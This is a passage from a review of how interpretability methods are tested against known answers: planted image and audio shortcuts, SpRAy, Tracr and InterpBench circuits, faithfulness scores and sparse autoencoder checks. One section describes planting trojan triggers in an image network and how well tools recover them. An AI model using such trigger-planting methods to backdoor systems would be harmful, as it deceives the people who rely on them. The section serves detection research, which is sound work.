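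### Tags, stripes and blurred backgrounds

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations help a person find a shortcut they don't already suspect. They used photographs of ten dog breeds, X-rays of knees with arthritis, and X-rays of hands, from which a network estimates a child's stage of development. They planted one of three cues in the training images of a single class: a small hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes, or a blurred background.

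They then measured whether each network had learned the shortcut. For a network *f* and a class *c* that the cue predicts, the spurious score is

P( *f*(*x* with the cue) = *c*, given that *f*(*x*) ≠ *c* ).

If a network assigns 200 untagged hand X-rays to classes other than "pre-puberty", and 180 of them switch to "pre-puberty" when the researchers add the tag, its score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues called a network spurious if its score was above 0.85, and normal if its score was below 0.1 for every class and all three cues.

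The answer key gives all the importance to the cue, which is a little too strict if the network uses the bones as well.

For heatmaps, the researchers measured similarity with SSIM in three comparisons.

| Measure | What it compares | What a high value means |
|---|---|---|
| Known signal | the spurious network's heatmaps for pictures with the cue, and the answer key | the method highlights the cue |
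| Cause for concern | the two networks' heatmaps for pictures without the cue | a developer who sees only such pictures gets no warning |
| False alarm | the two networks' heatmaps for pictures with the cue | the normal network looks as if it relies on the cue too |

As a rough guide, they treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The results for the hand X-rays were as follows.

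| | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, known signal | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag, cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag, false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Blur, known signal | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

The heatmaps highlighted a visible tag fairly well but hardly responded to the blur. They also highlighted the tag in networks that did not rely on it. On the dog photographs, the plain gradients of normal networks matched the answer key slightly better (0.76) than those of networks that had learned the shortcut (0.71). This fits the later finding by Clark and colleagues that explanations mark conspicuous objects as important whatever the network has learned.

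Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the cause-for-concern values that heatmaps of pictures without the cue give no warning. The values support this for guided backpropagation, but those for the other three methods count as weak similarity on the researchers' own scale, so those heatmaps did differ. However, a developer usually has no second network for comparison, and two normal networks with different random seeds might also produce quite different heatmaps.

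The concept method TCAV tests only the concepts that its user supplies. The researchers supplied the planted cues and six parts of the hand that radiologists examine, with example images of those parts marked by a radiologist. TCAV detected reliance on the tag and the stripes, but not on the blur. The scores for the parts of the hand did not differ significantly between normal and spurious networks, so a developer who had not tested for the tag would not have learned about it. However, TCAV raised fewer false alarms than the heatmaps.

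The researchers also tried ACE, which makes its own list of concepts by cutting pictures into segments. It isolated the tag in only a quarter of the examples, and it did not work for the stripes or the blur.

The data attribution method was influence functions, which estimate how much each training picture affects the loss on a particular test picture. When the test picture contained the cue, the top-ranked training pictures contained it more often for spurious networks than for normal ones. This was true of all three cues, including the blur. But the developer has to choose a test picture with the cue and then notice what the top-ranked pictures have in common. A common quality check for such rankings is the share of top-ranked pictures that belong to the test picture's class. That share was also higher for the spurious networks, so a developer who relied on it would have trusted the defective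 network more.

### The user study

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, to assess classifiers of dog breeds. The researchers warned one group about possible shortcuts but not the other. Participants saw a classifier's predictions, either alone or with one of three kinds of explanation. They then rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

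| Explanation | Normal, no warning | Normal, warning | Spurious, no warning | Spurious, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Participants who had not been warned did not reject the spurious classifier, whichever explanation they saw. Those who had been warned rejected it only when they saw TCAV scores, which listed the planted cue by name.

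The explanations may have had a small effect even without a warning. The median rating of the spurious classifier was 3 with an explanation and 4 without one, and the difference from the control was statistically significant for all three methods. But a 3 is the middle of the scale, so these participants were unsure at most. The normal classifier still got a 4 with heatmaps or TCAV scores, but the influential pictures lowered its rating as much as the spurious classifier's. The medians are also a bit erratic, since participants who had a warning but no explanation rated the spurious classifier higher than the normal one.

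### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) that explanations often contain evidence of a shortcut even if people miss it. They replaced the human judge with a second classifier, which is given only an explanation and predicts whether the network being explained relies on a shortcut.

For each planted cue, the researchers trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. They trained the judge on explanations of 70 networks of each kind and tested it on explanations of the remaining 60. The judge's accuracy on those 60 is the Explainer Divergence Score, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

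The idea comes from information theory. If *P* is the distribution of explanations from one kind of network and *Q* the distribution from the other, the lowest loss a judge can reach, measured in bits, is

1 − *D*(*P*, *Q*),

where *D* is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. Real judges rarely came close enough to the minimum for the loss to be a good estimate, so the researchers used accuracy instead.

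They also showed that the similarity measures of Adebayo and colleagues can be hard to interpret. They compared two invented heatmap methods, an ideal one that highlights exactly what it should and a useless one that returns noise. The cause-for-concern values were 0.991 for the ideal method and 0.996 for the useless one, so this measure hardly distinguished them. The divergence scores were 0.82 and 0.51, respectively.

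Cardozo and colleagues then tested real explanation methods on two collections of simple artificial images, using a small square, a stripe or noise as the shortcut. The table gives the range of scores across the three shortcuts.

| Collection | Integrated gradients | Influential training examples | Concept extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites (flat shapes) | 0.72–0.83 | 0.80–0.89 | 0.71–0.74 |
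| 3dshapes (scenes with solid objects) | 0.99–1.00 | 0.68–0.87 | 0.57–0.72 |

On 3dshapes, the judge was right at least 98% of the time even for pictures that did not contain the cue and belonged to classes unrelated to it. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in these heatmaps that would let a person detect the shortcut.

The two results are compatible. Adebayo and colleagues measured how similar the explanations looked and what people decided after seeing them, while Cardozo and colleagues tested whether the explanations differed in any way that a trained judge could use. Their judge was trained on 140 networks labelled for this particular shortcut, and building such a set requires already knowing what the shortcut is. The method would be much more useful if a judge trained on squares and stripes could also recognise networks that rely on something else, but the researchers trained a separate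 judge for each cue.

### Sorting the heatmaps of a whole collection

Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) is meant to spare people from looking through hundreds of heatmaps one at a time. Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced it in the study that described the horse classifier. It works as follows:

1. Software draws a heatmap *h* for every picture of a class.
2. It calculates the similarity of each pair, for example *s*ᵢⱼ = exp(−‖*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ‖² / 2σ²), and keeps only the links between close neighbours.
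3. It puts these similarities in a matrix *S* and computes the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of *L* = *I* − *D*⁻¹*S*, where *D* is a diagonal matrix containing the row sums of *S*.
4. It uses the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues as coordinates, so that similar heatmaps end up close together, and divides them into groups.
5. A person looks at each group and decides whether it represents a sensible way to recognise the class.

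The eigenvalues suggest how many groups there are. If the heatmaps formed three groups with no links between them, exactly three eigenvalues would be zero. In practice, a clear jump after the first few small eigenvalues suggests distinct groups.

SpRAy sorted the heatmaps for the Fisher vector classifier's horse pictures into four groups. The heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider in one group, and the hurdles and other equipment in another. In the remaining two groups they highlighted the copyright tag, with upright pictures in one and wide pictures in the other, presumably because the tag was in a different place in each.

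SpRAy also exposed a shortcut in the neural network that had recognised horses properly. The network needed square pictures, so the researchers had padded the borders of those that weren't square. In aeroplane pictures, the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network used it to recognise aeroplanes. The researchers had looked through heatmaps for all 20 categories without noticing this. After SpRAy revealed it, they changed the padding, which strongly affected the network's output. This is only one case, but the change confirmed a shortcut they hadn't suspected.

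Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy more systematically in April 2026. They used five collections, four of them in two versions with 1,000 pictures for training and validation. In these versions, one or two combinations of class and cue were rare, with ten pictures each. In one version of the smiling task, for example, nearly all smiling people had a bold watermark and nearly all others had a faint one. The researchers used SpRAy to divide each class by cue. The table shows what percentage of the pictures SpRAy assigned to a rare group belonged there.

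| Task | Shortcut | Two rare groups | One rare group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a small square | brightness of the background | 100% and 82% | 100% |
| Smiling or not | boldness of a watermark | 20% and 58% | no usable groups |
| Blond or not | gender | no usable groups | no usable groups |
| Cancer in tissue samples | colour cast from the hospital | 73% in one class, none in the other | 82% |
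| Maturity of ovarian follicles | size of the follicle | 76% and 63% | – |

The follicle collection had only one version, and its smaller groups were less rare. In the smiling task, SpRAy put 30 pictures in the group showing unsmiling people and a bold watermark, but only six belonged there.

Even these results took a lot of work. Automatic grouping almost never produced usable groups, so Delzer and Bender plotted the heatmaps in two dimensions and drew the groups by hand. They also tried many settings, including different network layers from which to take the relevance scores. They already knew which cue they were looking for, and they doubt that someone who didn't could have got the same results.

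SpRAy sometimes found patterns that nobody had planted. In the tissue samples it grouped some pictures by a black bar that appeared in only one class, and in the hair-colour task it often grouped pictures by background colour. A testbed can only score a method on finding the shortcut that its designers know about, and Delzer and Bender treat these other patterns as distractions from the planted cue. The patterns might have been the most useful findings for a developer who suspected no shortcut, although nobody tested whether the networks relied on them.

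### Putting the cue into words

Another way to reduce the work is to have software describe what many explanations have in common. *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) does this for sound. Its pipeline divides each recording into tenth-of-a-second pieces, silences different combinations of them, and measures how much the classifier's output changes. It then keeps the most important 10% of the recording and silences the rest. Six audio-language models, which answer questions about sound, describe what remains. For each of the six, a language model reads the descriptions of 30 recordings per class and lists five concepts that recur in that class but not in the others. The pipeline reports a concept if at least three of the six lists include it.

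The researchers trained classifiers to recognise five kinds of sound. In one version of the training data, the target sound was always accompanied by a second sound, as in laughter with applause. They considered a classifier to have learned the shortcut if its balanced accuracy fell significantly when the second sound was missing from the test recordings.

| Target and accompanying sound | Accuracy with it | Accuracy without it | Concepts reported |
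|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.94 | 0.87 | laughter, applause |
| Car, male speech | 0.90 | 0.77 | male speech, car engine |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.85 | 0.58 | speaking, water splashing |
| Bird, wind | 0.89 | 0.71 | bird chirping, continuous sound |
| Dog, clock | 0.79 | 0.80 | dog barking, sneezing, grunting, whimpering |

The classifiers learned four of the five shortcuts. The pipeline named three of those four and described the other, the wind, only as "continuous sound". The dog classifier had not learned to use the fifth shortcut, the clock, and the pipeline did not mention it.

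Bolaños and colleagues report no false alarms, but this refers only to the sounds they had planted. For an applause classifier trained without laughter, the pipeline listed "beep", "crowd noise" and "explosion" alongside applause. They traced the beep to music that the pipeline had cut into fragments, and they think the audio-language models mistook dense applause for an explosion. A developer would have to investigate all three extra sounds.

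The pipeline may also list sounds that are easy to hear, whether or not the classifier uses them. The explanations for classifiers trained without a shortcut apparently came from recordings that lacked the accompanying sound, so "laughter" could not have appeared on their lists. Only the clock tests whether the pipeline leaves out a sound that is present but unused, and the audio-language models may have trouble detecting a ticking clock. A better test would run the pipeline on recordings with laughter and a classifier that does not use laughter.

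*Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic, 2024) reports an unplanned shortcut in text. The researchers wanted to separate harmful prompts about biological weapons from harmless ones. They used an SAE to turn a language model's activations into features, then trained a simple classifier on the features. Such a classifier gives each feature one weight, so a developer can sort the features by weight and read the texts that activate the most influential ones.

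One feature counted strongly towards "harmless", although it responded to instructions about academic formatting, such as word limits and italics. The researchers describe much of the training data as synthetic, so language models probably wrote it. In three of the synthetic collections, the feature was active in 10% to 15% of the examples, most of them harmless. When the researchers removed the feature and retrained the classifier, performance fell on most of the synthetic collections but stayed about the same on prompts written by people. A shortcut that exists only in the synthetic data would produce this pattern.

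Bricken and colleagues present these results as preliminary, and without an answer key nobody knows how many artefacts they missed. The method also requires a classifier that works directly on SAE features. It is still a promising way to find a cue that nobody suspected. Other researchers have removed gender features in a similar way to stop a classifier of professions from using them.

### Generating inputs that the collection lacks

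All these methods need examples that contain the cue. If the available data have none, software can try to generate them. Casper, Li and colleagues tested this in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) using trojans, which are planted rules that make a network give a wrong answer whenever a certain trigger appears.

The researchers planted 12 trojans in a ResNet-50 by altering a small share of its training pictures. Four triggers were patches, such as a smiley face that made the network label a picture "bullfrog". Four were styles applied to the whole picture, such as a jellybean texture. The other four were ordinary objects in the picture, such as a fork, which made the network label it "cicada".

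They first gave 16 heatmap methods an advantage by applying them to pictures that already contained a patch. Only occlusion, which covers parts of the picture and measures the change in the classifier's output, consistently matched the location of the patch better than an edge detector did.

They then tried nine tools that start without any example of the trigger and generate images that push the network towards the wrong answer. For each tool, 100 people looked at the images and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Participants chose correctly 47% of the time with the best tool, and 49% with the images from all nine tools together. With the best tool, they recognised the ordinary objects about 80% of the time and the patches about half the time, but did no better than guessing on the styles.

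Finding a real shortcut would probably be harder. The tools were given the wrong answer that the trigger was meant to produce, and the participants had to pick the trigger from a short list instead of naming it unaided. Casper and colleagues add that networks learn trojans unusually strongly, so real faults may leave weaker traces.

Counterfactual explanations also generate new pictures, but they do it by changing an existing picture just enough to change the classifier's output. If the output switches from "not smiling" to "smiling" because a watermark became bolder while the mouth stayed the same, a person can see the problem without having suspected watermarks. Bender and colleagues' method, CFKD, uses these explanations to correct classifiers. A teacher, who may be a person or another network, checks whether the intended concept has really changed. If it hasn't, the method adds the new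 picture to the training set with its original label and retrains the classifier.

Delzer and Bender compared CFKD with four other ways to correct a classifier. DFR retrains only the last layer, on equal numbers of pictures from each group. Group DRO gives more weight to groups with large errors. P-ClArC removes the direction that represents the cue from the activations, and RR-ClArC penalises the network for being sensitive to that direction. All four need labels showing which pictures contain the cue. The table gives accuracy averaged over the four combinations of class and cue, using the true labels for the cue.

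| Task | Uncorrected | CFKD | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, two rare groups | 51.1% | 94.5% | 52.1% | 61.3% | 78.6% | 79.6% |
| Smiling, two rare groups | 51.3% | 79.6% | 57.5% | 56.3% | 65.9% | 68.7% |
| Blond, one rare group | 76.2% | 87.2% | 76.9% | 77.2% | 77.1% | 78.6% |
| Cancer, one rare group | 75.4% | 75.4% | 81.8% | 81.0% | 81.5% | 75.1% |
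| Follicles | 72.5% | 83.9% | 82.7% | 79.2% | 76.6% | 79.8% |

CFKD did best in six of the nine tests. When the other methods had to use SpRAy's labels, their results usually got worse. RR-ClArC fell to 57.0% on the smiling task and to 68.8% on the follicles, which is below the uncorrected network. But on the squares it rose to 86.8%, even though SpRAy's labels were nearly perfect there. Chance clearly played a large part, because each rare group had only two pictures in the validation set that the researchers used to choose between versions of a network.

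The comparison also favours CFKD in some ways. Both researchers had helped develop it, and they gave DFR pictures that the network had already trained on, although DFR's inventors recommend using new ones. CFKD's teacher was a network trained on balanced data, in which the shortcut did not predict the label. A developer who had such data could train the classifier on them directly. A person could have acted as the teacher instead, but would have had to judge about 4,000 generated pictures for each collection of 1,000.

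## Can the internal mechanism be recovered when it is known?

Knowing which inputs a model relies on doesn't tell us how the model turns them into an answer. Research on circuits and SAEs tries to find that out. To test these methods, researchers need models whose internal calculation they already know.

Even when a network reaches perfect accuracy on a task with a well-understood solution, that solution is not a reliable answer key, because the network may have learned a different algorithm. Image networks pose the same problem, since designing the dataset does not determine which features the network uses.

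### The clock and the pizza

The standard example is modular addition, where sums wrap around as on a clock face, so that 10 + 3 = 1 on a 12-hour dial. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add two numbers *a* and *b* on a dial with 59 positions. About a third of the one-layer networks that reached 100% accuracy represented the numbers as points on circles, with *a* at the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/59 for some whole number *k*. Zhong and colleagues found two ways that networks compute the answer from such a circle.

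The clock algorithm adds the two angles. This requires multiplication, because cos(*wa* + *wb*) = cos *wa* · cos *wb* − sin *wa* · sin *wb*. The network then gives every candidate answer *c* the score

*Q*(clock) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)),

which is highest when *c* is the correct sum.

The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two points instead. On a 12-hour dial, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°, and their midpoint lies at 15° from the centre. The midpoint of 6 and 7 lies at 195°, in exactly the opposite direction. Both pairs add up to 1, and doubling either angle gives 30°, which is one o'clock. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network only has to work out which line it is on. For this it needs absolute values, which ordinary layers produce easily, and no multiplication. Its scores are

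*Q*(pizza) = |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| · cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)).

The extra factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. When the two numbers are opposite each other on the dial, this distance is zero, and the midpoint no longer distinguishes between different sums. For example, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums differ. The networks solve this problem by using several circles with different values of *k*. When the researchers left one pizza network with a single circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles it was 91.4%, and with all six it was 100%.

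Accuracy can't distinguish a complete clock network from a complete pizza network, because both are always right. Zhong and colleagues instead used the extra factor, which should make the correct answer's score depend on *a* − *b* in a pizza network. They measured how much of the variation in this score remained among pairs with the same *a* − *b*, and got 0.17 for one network and 0.85 for another.

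A formula can fit a network's scores well even when the network uses a different one. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that the clock and pizza formulas each explain 81% of the variance in scores generated by the other. This figure follows from the extra factor in the pizza formula, whose average is 2/π and whose average square is 1/2, since (2/π)² / (1/2) = 8/π² ≈ 0.81. A researcher who knew only the clock formula could easily have taken such a fit as confirmation that the network used it. In Zhong and colleagues' pizza network, the clock formula explained about 75% of the variance for a single circle, and the pizza formula explained 99%.

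Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, questioned whether there are two algorithms at all. They trained hundreds of networks and examined together all the neurons that used the same *k*. In both designs that Zhong and colleagues had compared, the signals entering the first layer of neurons formed the disc of midpoints that the pizza algorithm predicts. They found the same disc in a network that Zhong and colleagues had published as a clock, and concluded that the clock does not arise naturally in practice.

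*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes all these networks as using versions of one strategy. Each value of *k* narrows the answer down to a group of candidates, and only the correct answer belongs to every group. The paper compares the differences between networks to those between two programs that search a graph in the same order but store their lists differently.

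The measured difference between 0.17 and 0.85 remains, so whether two networks use "the same algorithm" depends on how detailed the description has to be. Grading an explanation method on modular addition would first require settling on a level of detail, and researchers with full access to these tiny networks have not agreed on one.

### Turning a program into a transformer

The alternative is to start from the algorithm. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) is a compiler that turns a short program into transformer weights, much as other researchers have set the weights of image networks by hand.

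A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each position in a text, and each layer in turn reads from these lists and adds to them. Attention heads bring in information from other positions. Small networks called MLPs come between the attention heads and work on each position separately.

One of the example programs calculates what fraction of the letters so far are an "x". It has two steps:

- Mark each position with 1 if its letter is "x" and with 0 if it isn't.
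- At each position, average the marks from the beginning up to that point.

For the input "xacx", the marks are 1, 0, 0, 1 and the output is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. Tracr compiles the program as follows:

1. It draws a graph of the calculation, from letters to marks to averages.
2. It works out which values each step can produce. A mark can only be 0 or 1.
3. It translates each step into a block of ready-made weights. Marking a letter involves one position at a time, so it becomes an MLP. Averaging involves other positions, so it becomes an attention head.
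4. It assigns the blocks to layers so that the marks are ready before the averaging begins.
5. It reserves a separate place in the list of numbers for each variable. In this case, 12 of the 14 numbers hold the input, one holds the mark and one holds the average.
6. It writes everything out as ordinary weight matrices.

The finished transformer has two attention layers and two MLPs, and we know what each one does. The first MLP marks the letters, and the second attention layer averages the marks. The first attention layer and the last MLP do nothing, because the program doesn't need them.

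Lindner and colleagues concede that such models are not necessarily realistic. Most of the weights are zero and each variable is stored separately, whereas trained networks usually mix variables together. This regularity makes the models unusually easy to read. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) trained another network to reconstruct the program from the weights. It reproduced the program exactly in over 30% of the test cases and produced a program that did the same thing in over 70%.

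### Training a natural-looking network around a fixed circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) built *InterpBench*, a collection of 86 small transformers, 85 of them based on compiled programs. They trained each one from scratch with strict interchange intervention training, to try to keep the known circuit without the artificial weights.

For the program above, they would first choose which part of the new network must do each job. The first MLP has to produce the marks, and one randomly chosen head in the second attention layer has to do the averaging. The new network's other heads are spare. Training then combines three penalties.

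The first penalty applies when parts of the new network don't perform their assigned functions. Take the input "xacx" and a second input, "axxa", whose marks are 0, 1, 1, 0. Putting the second set of marks into the compiled model while it processes "xacx" changes its output to 0, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2. The researchers make the same swap in the new network, replacing the output of its first MLP with what that MLP produced for "axxa". The penalty grows with the difference between the two models' outputs after the swap.

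The second penalty is for spare parts that affect the answer. The researchers replace a spare head's output with the one it produced for "axxa". This should not change the answer, so any departure from 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 increases the penalty. The third penalty is the ordinary one for wrong answers when no outputs have been replaced.

An earlier version of the method lacked the second penalty, and its networks could satisfy the other two with the wrong circuit. Suppose a network should compute 3*x* + 2, and the chosen part does so, but one spare part adds *x* and another subtracts it. The two spare parts cancel out, so the output is always correct, even after swaps in the chosen part. But replacing either spare part alone changes the output, so the real circuit is larger than the answer key. Gupta and colleagues found that spare parts often did affect the output in networks trained with the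 earlier version.

The researchers trained their 16 main models until each passed both kinds of swap on every validation example. The weight distribution they show looks much like an ordinarily trained network's. However, the circuit is known with slightly less certainty than in a compiled model. When the researchers set the spare parts' outputs to zero instead of swapping or averaging them, some of the parts affected the answer. The second penalty allows this, because a spare part may contribute the same amount to every answer and the rest of the network may depend on that amount.

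Gupta and colleagues then tested five methods for finding circuits. ACDC, which removes connections one at a time and keeps those whose removal changes the output, did significantly better than three of the others and about as well as the fourth, EAP with integrated gradients. The researchers noticed that their models had unusually small gradients, perhaps because the models were trained until they performed perfectly. The three methods that did worse all depend on gradients, so the training procedure may partly explain the ranking.

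In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) trained a network to recognize circuits using 25 cases where the circuit was known, then tested it on 16 others. In the median test case, it had a 94.6% chance of rating a randomly chosen connection from the circuit above one from outside it. All the cases came from the same kind of training, so it may have learned features of InterpBench models that ordinary networks lack. This is hard to check because, as Tan and colleagues note, there is no established way to obtain a unique or provably correct circuit for a real transformer.

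### Agents that explain known circuits

After the components of a circuit are found, someone still has to work out what each one does. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (June 2026) gave this task to language models in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* The researchers took 84 InterpBench models with 163 circuit components and used the original programs to label what each component does.

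The agent receives the circuit and some examples of inputs and outputs. For each component, it writes code to observe the activations, proposes a hypothesis, and tests it by changing or swapping activations. If the hypothesis fails, the agent proposes another. Finally, it assigns each component one of five roles, such as "indicator" for the part that marks the letters. It also describes each component and the task the whole model performs. Two language models graded the descriptions, and the researchers kept the lower grade. The grades mostly agreed with those of two human judges on a sample.

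| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct role | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of description (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct task | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

The descriptions are the most important test, and the agents did worst on them. The role scores are less impressive than they look, because 72 of the 163 components are "mappers", so an agent that always gave that answer would score 44%. An agent might also guess the task from the examples without understanding the circuit.

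The three stronger models usually proposed hypotheses that fitted their observations. They failed more often when testing the hypotheses, because the plan was incomplete, the code crashed, or the agent never reached a conclusion. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests but had the most trouble running them. These failures seem easier to fix than a lack of ideas, and newer models will probably do better.

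Khan and colleagues also tested explanations of a circuit that Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model, uses to add three numbers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained 8 of its 10 components correctly, and GPT-5.4 explained 6 correctly and 3 partly. "Correctly" here means in agreement with other researchers' analysis of the circuit, which could itself be wrong.

### Scores that prefer the worse circuit

When nobody knows the true circuit, researchers usually test a proposed one by keeping the signals inside it, replacing those outside it, and measuring how closely the outputs match those of the whole model. They call the result a faithfulness score, although it compares only outputs.

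In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (October 2026), Geng, Zhang and colleagues tested whether this score identifies the better of two circuits. They started with ten known InterpBench circuits and four that other researchers had described in pretrained language models. They made variants by swapping some components for others, keeping all the circuits for a task the same size. They compared each circuit's faithfulness score on one set of prompts with how often it gave the same answer as the full model on another set.

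The results depended heavily on what replaced the outside signals. With signals from other prompts, the worse of two variants scored higher in 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs in the pretrained models and in 0.7% to 16.3% in the InterpBench models, though many of these mistakes were small. On a task about comparing years, the researchers counted correct answers instead of matches with the full model. With zeros, the score was wrong about 53% of the time on this task, and the circuits it wrongly ranked higher were correct 26 percentage points less often on average. In one InterpBench model, the worse circuit scored higher in 72% of comparisons between the known circuit and a variant, and in those cases it was worse by 61 points on average.

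The InterpBench failures with zeros are probably less alarming than they look. Spare parts in those models may add a constant that the circuit depends on, and setting them to zero removes it. But this doesn't explain the failures in the pretrained models. In those models, the researchers also compared circuits found by four automatic methods, using signals from other prompts, and the worse circuit scored higher in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs.

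Geng and colleagues think the replacements cause these mistakes by changing the signals that reach the circuit. A circuit that works well on unfamiliar signals may then score higher than one the model actually uses. To test this, they restored some of the original signals in 100 persistent mistakes, and the better circuit then scored higher in 96 of them. This supports their explanation for those cases, but it is little evidence of how common the effect is, because the researchers chose the cases.

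The study's own measure also tests behaviour, and a circuit that gives the model's answers on new prompts could still reach them in a different way. The study therefore shows that the usual score can fail even a test that is easier than recovering the mechanism.

The choice of which connections to keep can change the score even more. Some researchers keep every outgoing connection of each selected component, and others keep only the selected connections. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found that the first, more lenient method raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points.

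### Sparse autoencoders and planted features

SAEs look for features rather than circuits, and the InterpBench models are too small to test them well. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues built a separate testbed in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (February 2026). The true features were 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, and each artificial activation was a weighted sum of about 20 of them. Many researchers believe language models store concepts this way. The SAEs had room for exactly 3,200 features and used about 20 at a time, so the test suited them well.

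The usual measure of an SAE's success is explained variance,

1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (variance of the activations),

which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one that always returns the average. Korznikov and colleagues compared it with the share of true features for which the SAE had learned nearly the same direction.

In the more realistic version, some features were common and others very rare. All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, and BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7% to 9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common.

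The frequencies help explain how both numbers can be true. The researchers spread them evenly on a logarithmic scale, from about one activation in 16 to one in 300,000. The most common 8% of the features therefore account for about 55% of activity. An SAE that learns these and approximates the rest can reconstruct the activations fairly well. A rare shortcut, such as a tag in 1% of the pictures, could easily be among the features it leaves out.

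Rarity is only part of the problem. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, but BatchTopK recovered 3 of 3,200 while explaining about 67% of the variance.

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues made SAEs that could not have learned them properly. In some, they fixed either the features' directions or the patterns that activate the features at random values. In others, the directions could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. The table compares these baselines with ordinary SAEs on language models.

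| Measure | Ordinary SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automatic rating of how interpretable the features are | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing a particular fact by editing features | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Partly random SAEs can still learn. A direction that starts at right angles to a true feature can move until its cosine similarity with that feature is 0.6, which may be enough to pick up useful information, so the result doesn't show that ordinary SAEs learn nothing. But a similarity of 0.6 falls short of recovering the feature, and partly random SAEs score about the same as ordinary ones. A good score on these measures is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the features a model uses.

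### Descriptions that identify without explaining

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, October 2026) made a related argument about a newer method. A natural language autoencoder, which researchers at Anthropic introduced earlier that year, describes a language model's activations in English. One copy of the model turns an activation into a short text, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the text. Training rewards the pair for close reconstructions, which explained 60% to 80% of the variance in activations for three Claude models.

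Šekrst and Geld point out that a text can succeed at this without being true. A passport number can identify someone in a database, but it doesn't describe what the person does. Likewise, the second model may learn that a certain phrase goes with a certain activation, whether or not the phrase describes what the activation does in the network. Training penalizes straying from the initial writing style, which keeps the texts readable but doesn't make them accurate.

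They prefer to test explanations by intervening on the model. In an earlier study, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A feature for "Texas" became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced that feature with one for "California", the model answered "Sacramento". If the feature had not represented the state, the answer would probably not have changed in that way.

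The developers of natural language autoencoders have done similar tests. In one, the text for an activation suggested that the model planned to end a line of verse with "rabbit". They changed the word to "mouse", converted both texts back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activity. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept that such tests show a causal connection, but not that a description like "the model believes it is being tested" is correct. A state that only registered artificial-looking prompts could respond to the same intervention in the same way.

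The argument is about what reconstruction can prove, and Šekrst and Geld did not measure how often the descriptions are wrong. An experiment with planted mechanisms could measure this.

### When several explanations fit

Interventions don't always leave a single explanation either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network can compute this as "*a* or *b*, but not both", or as "*a* without *b*, or *b* without *a*".

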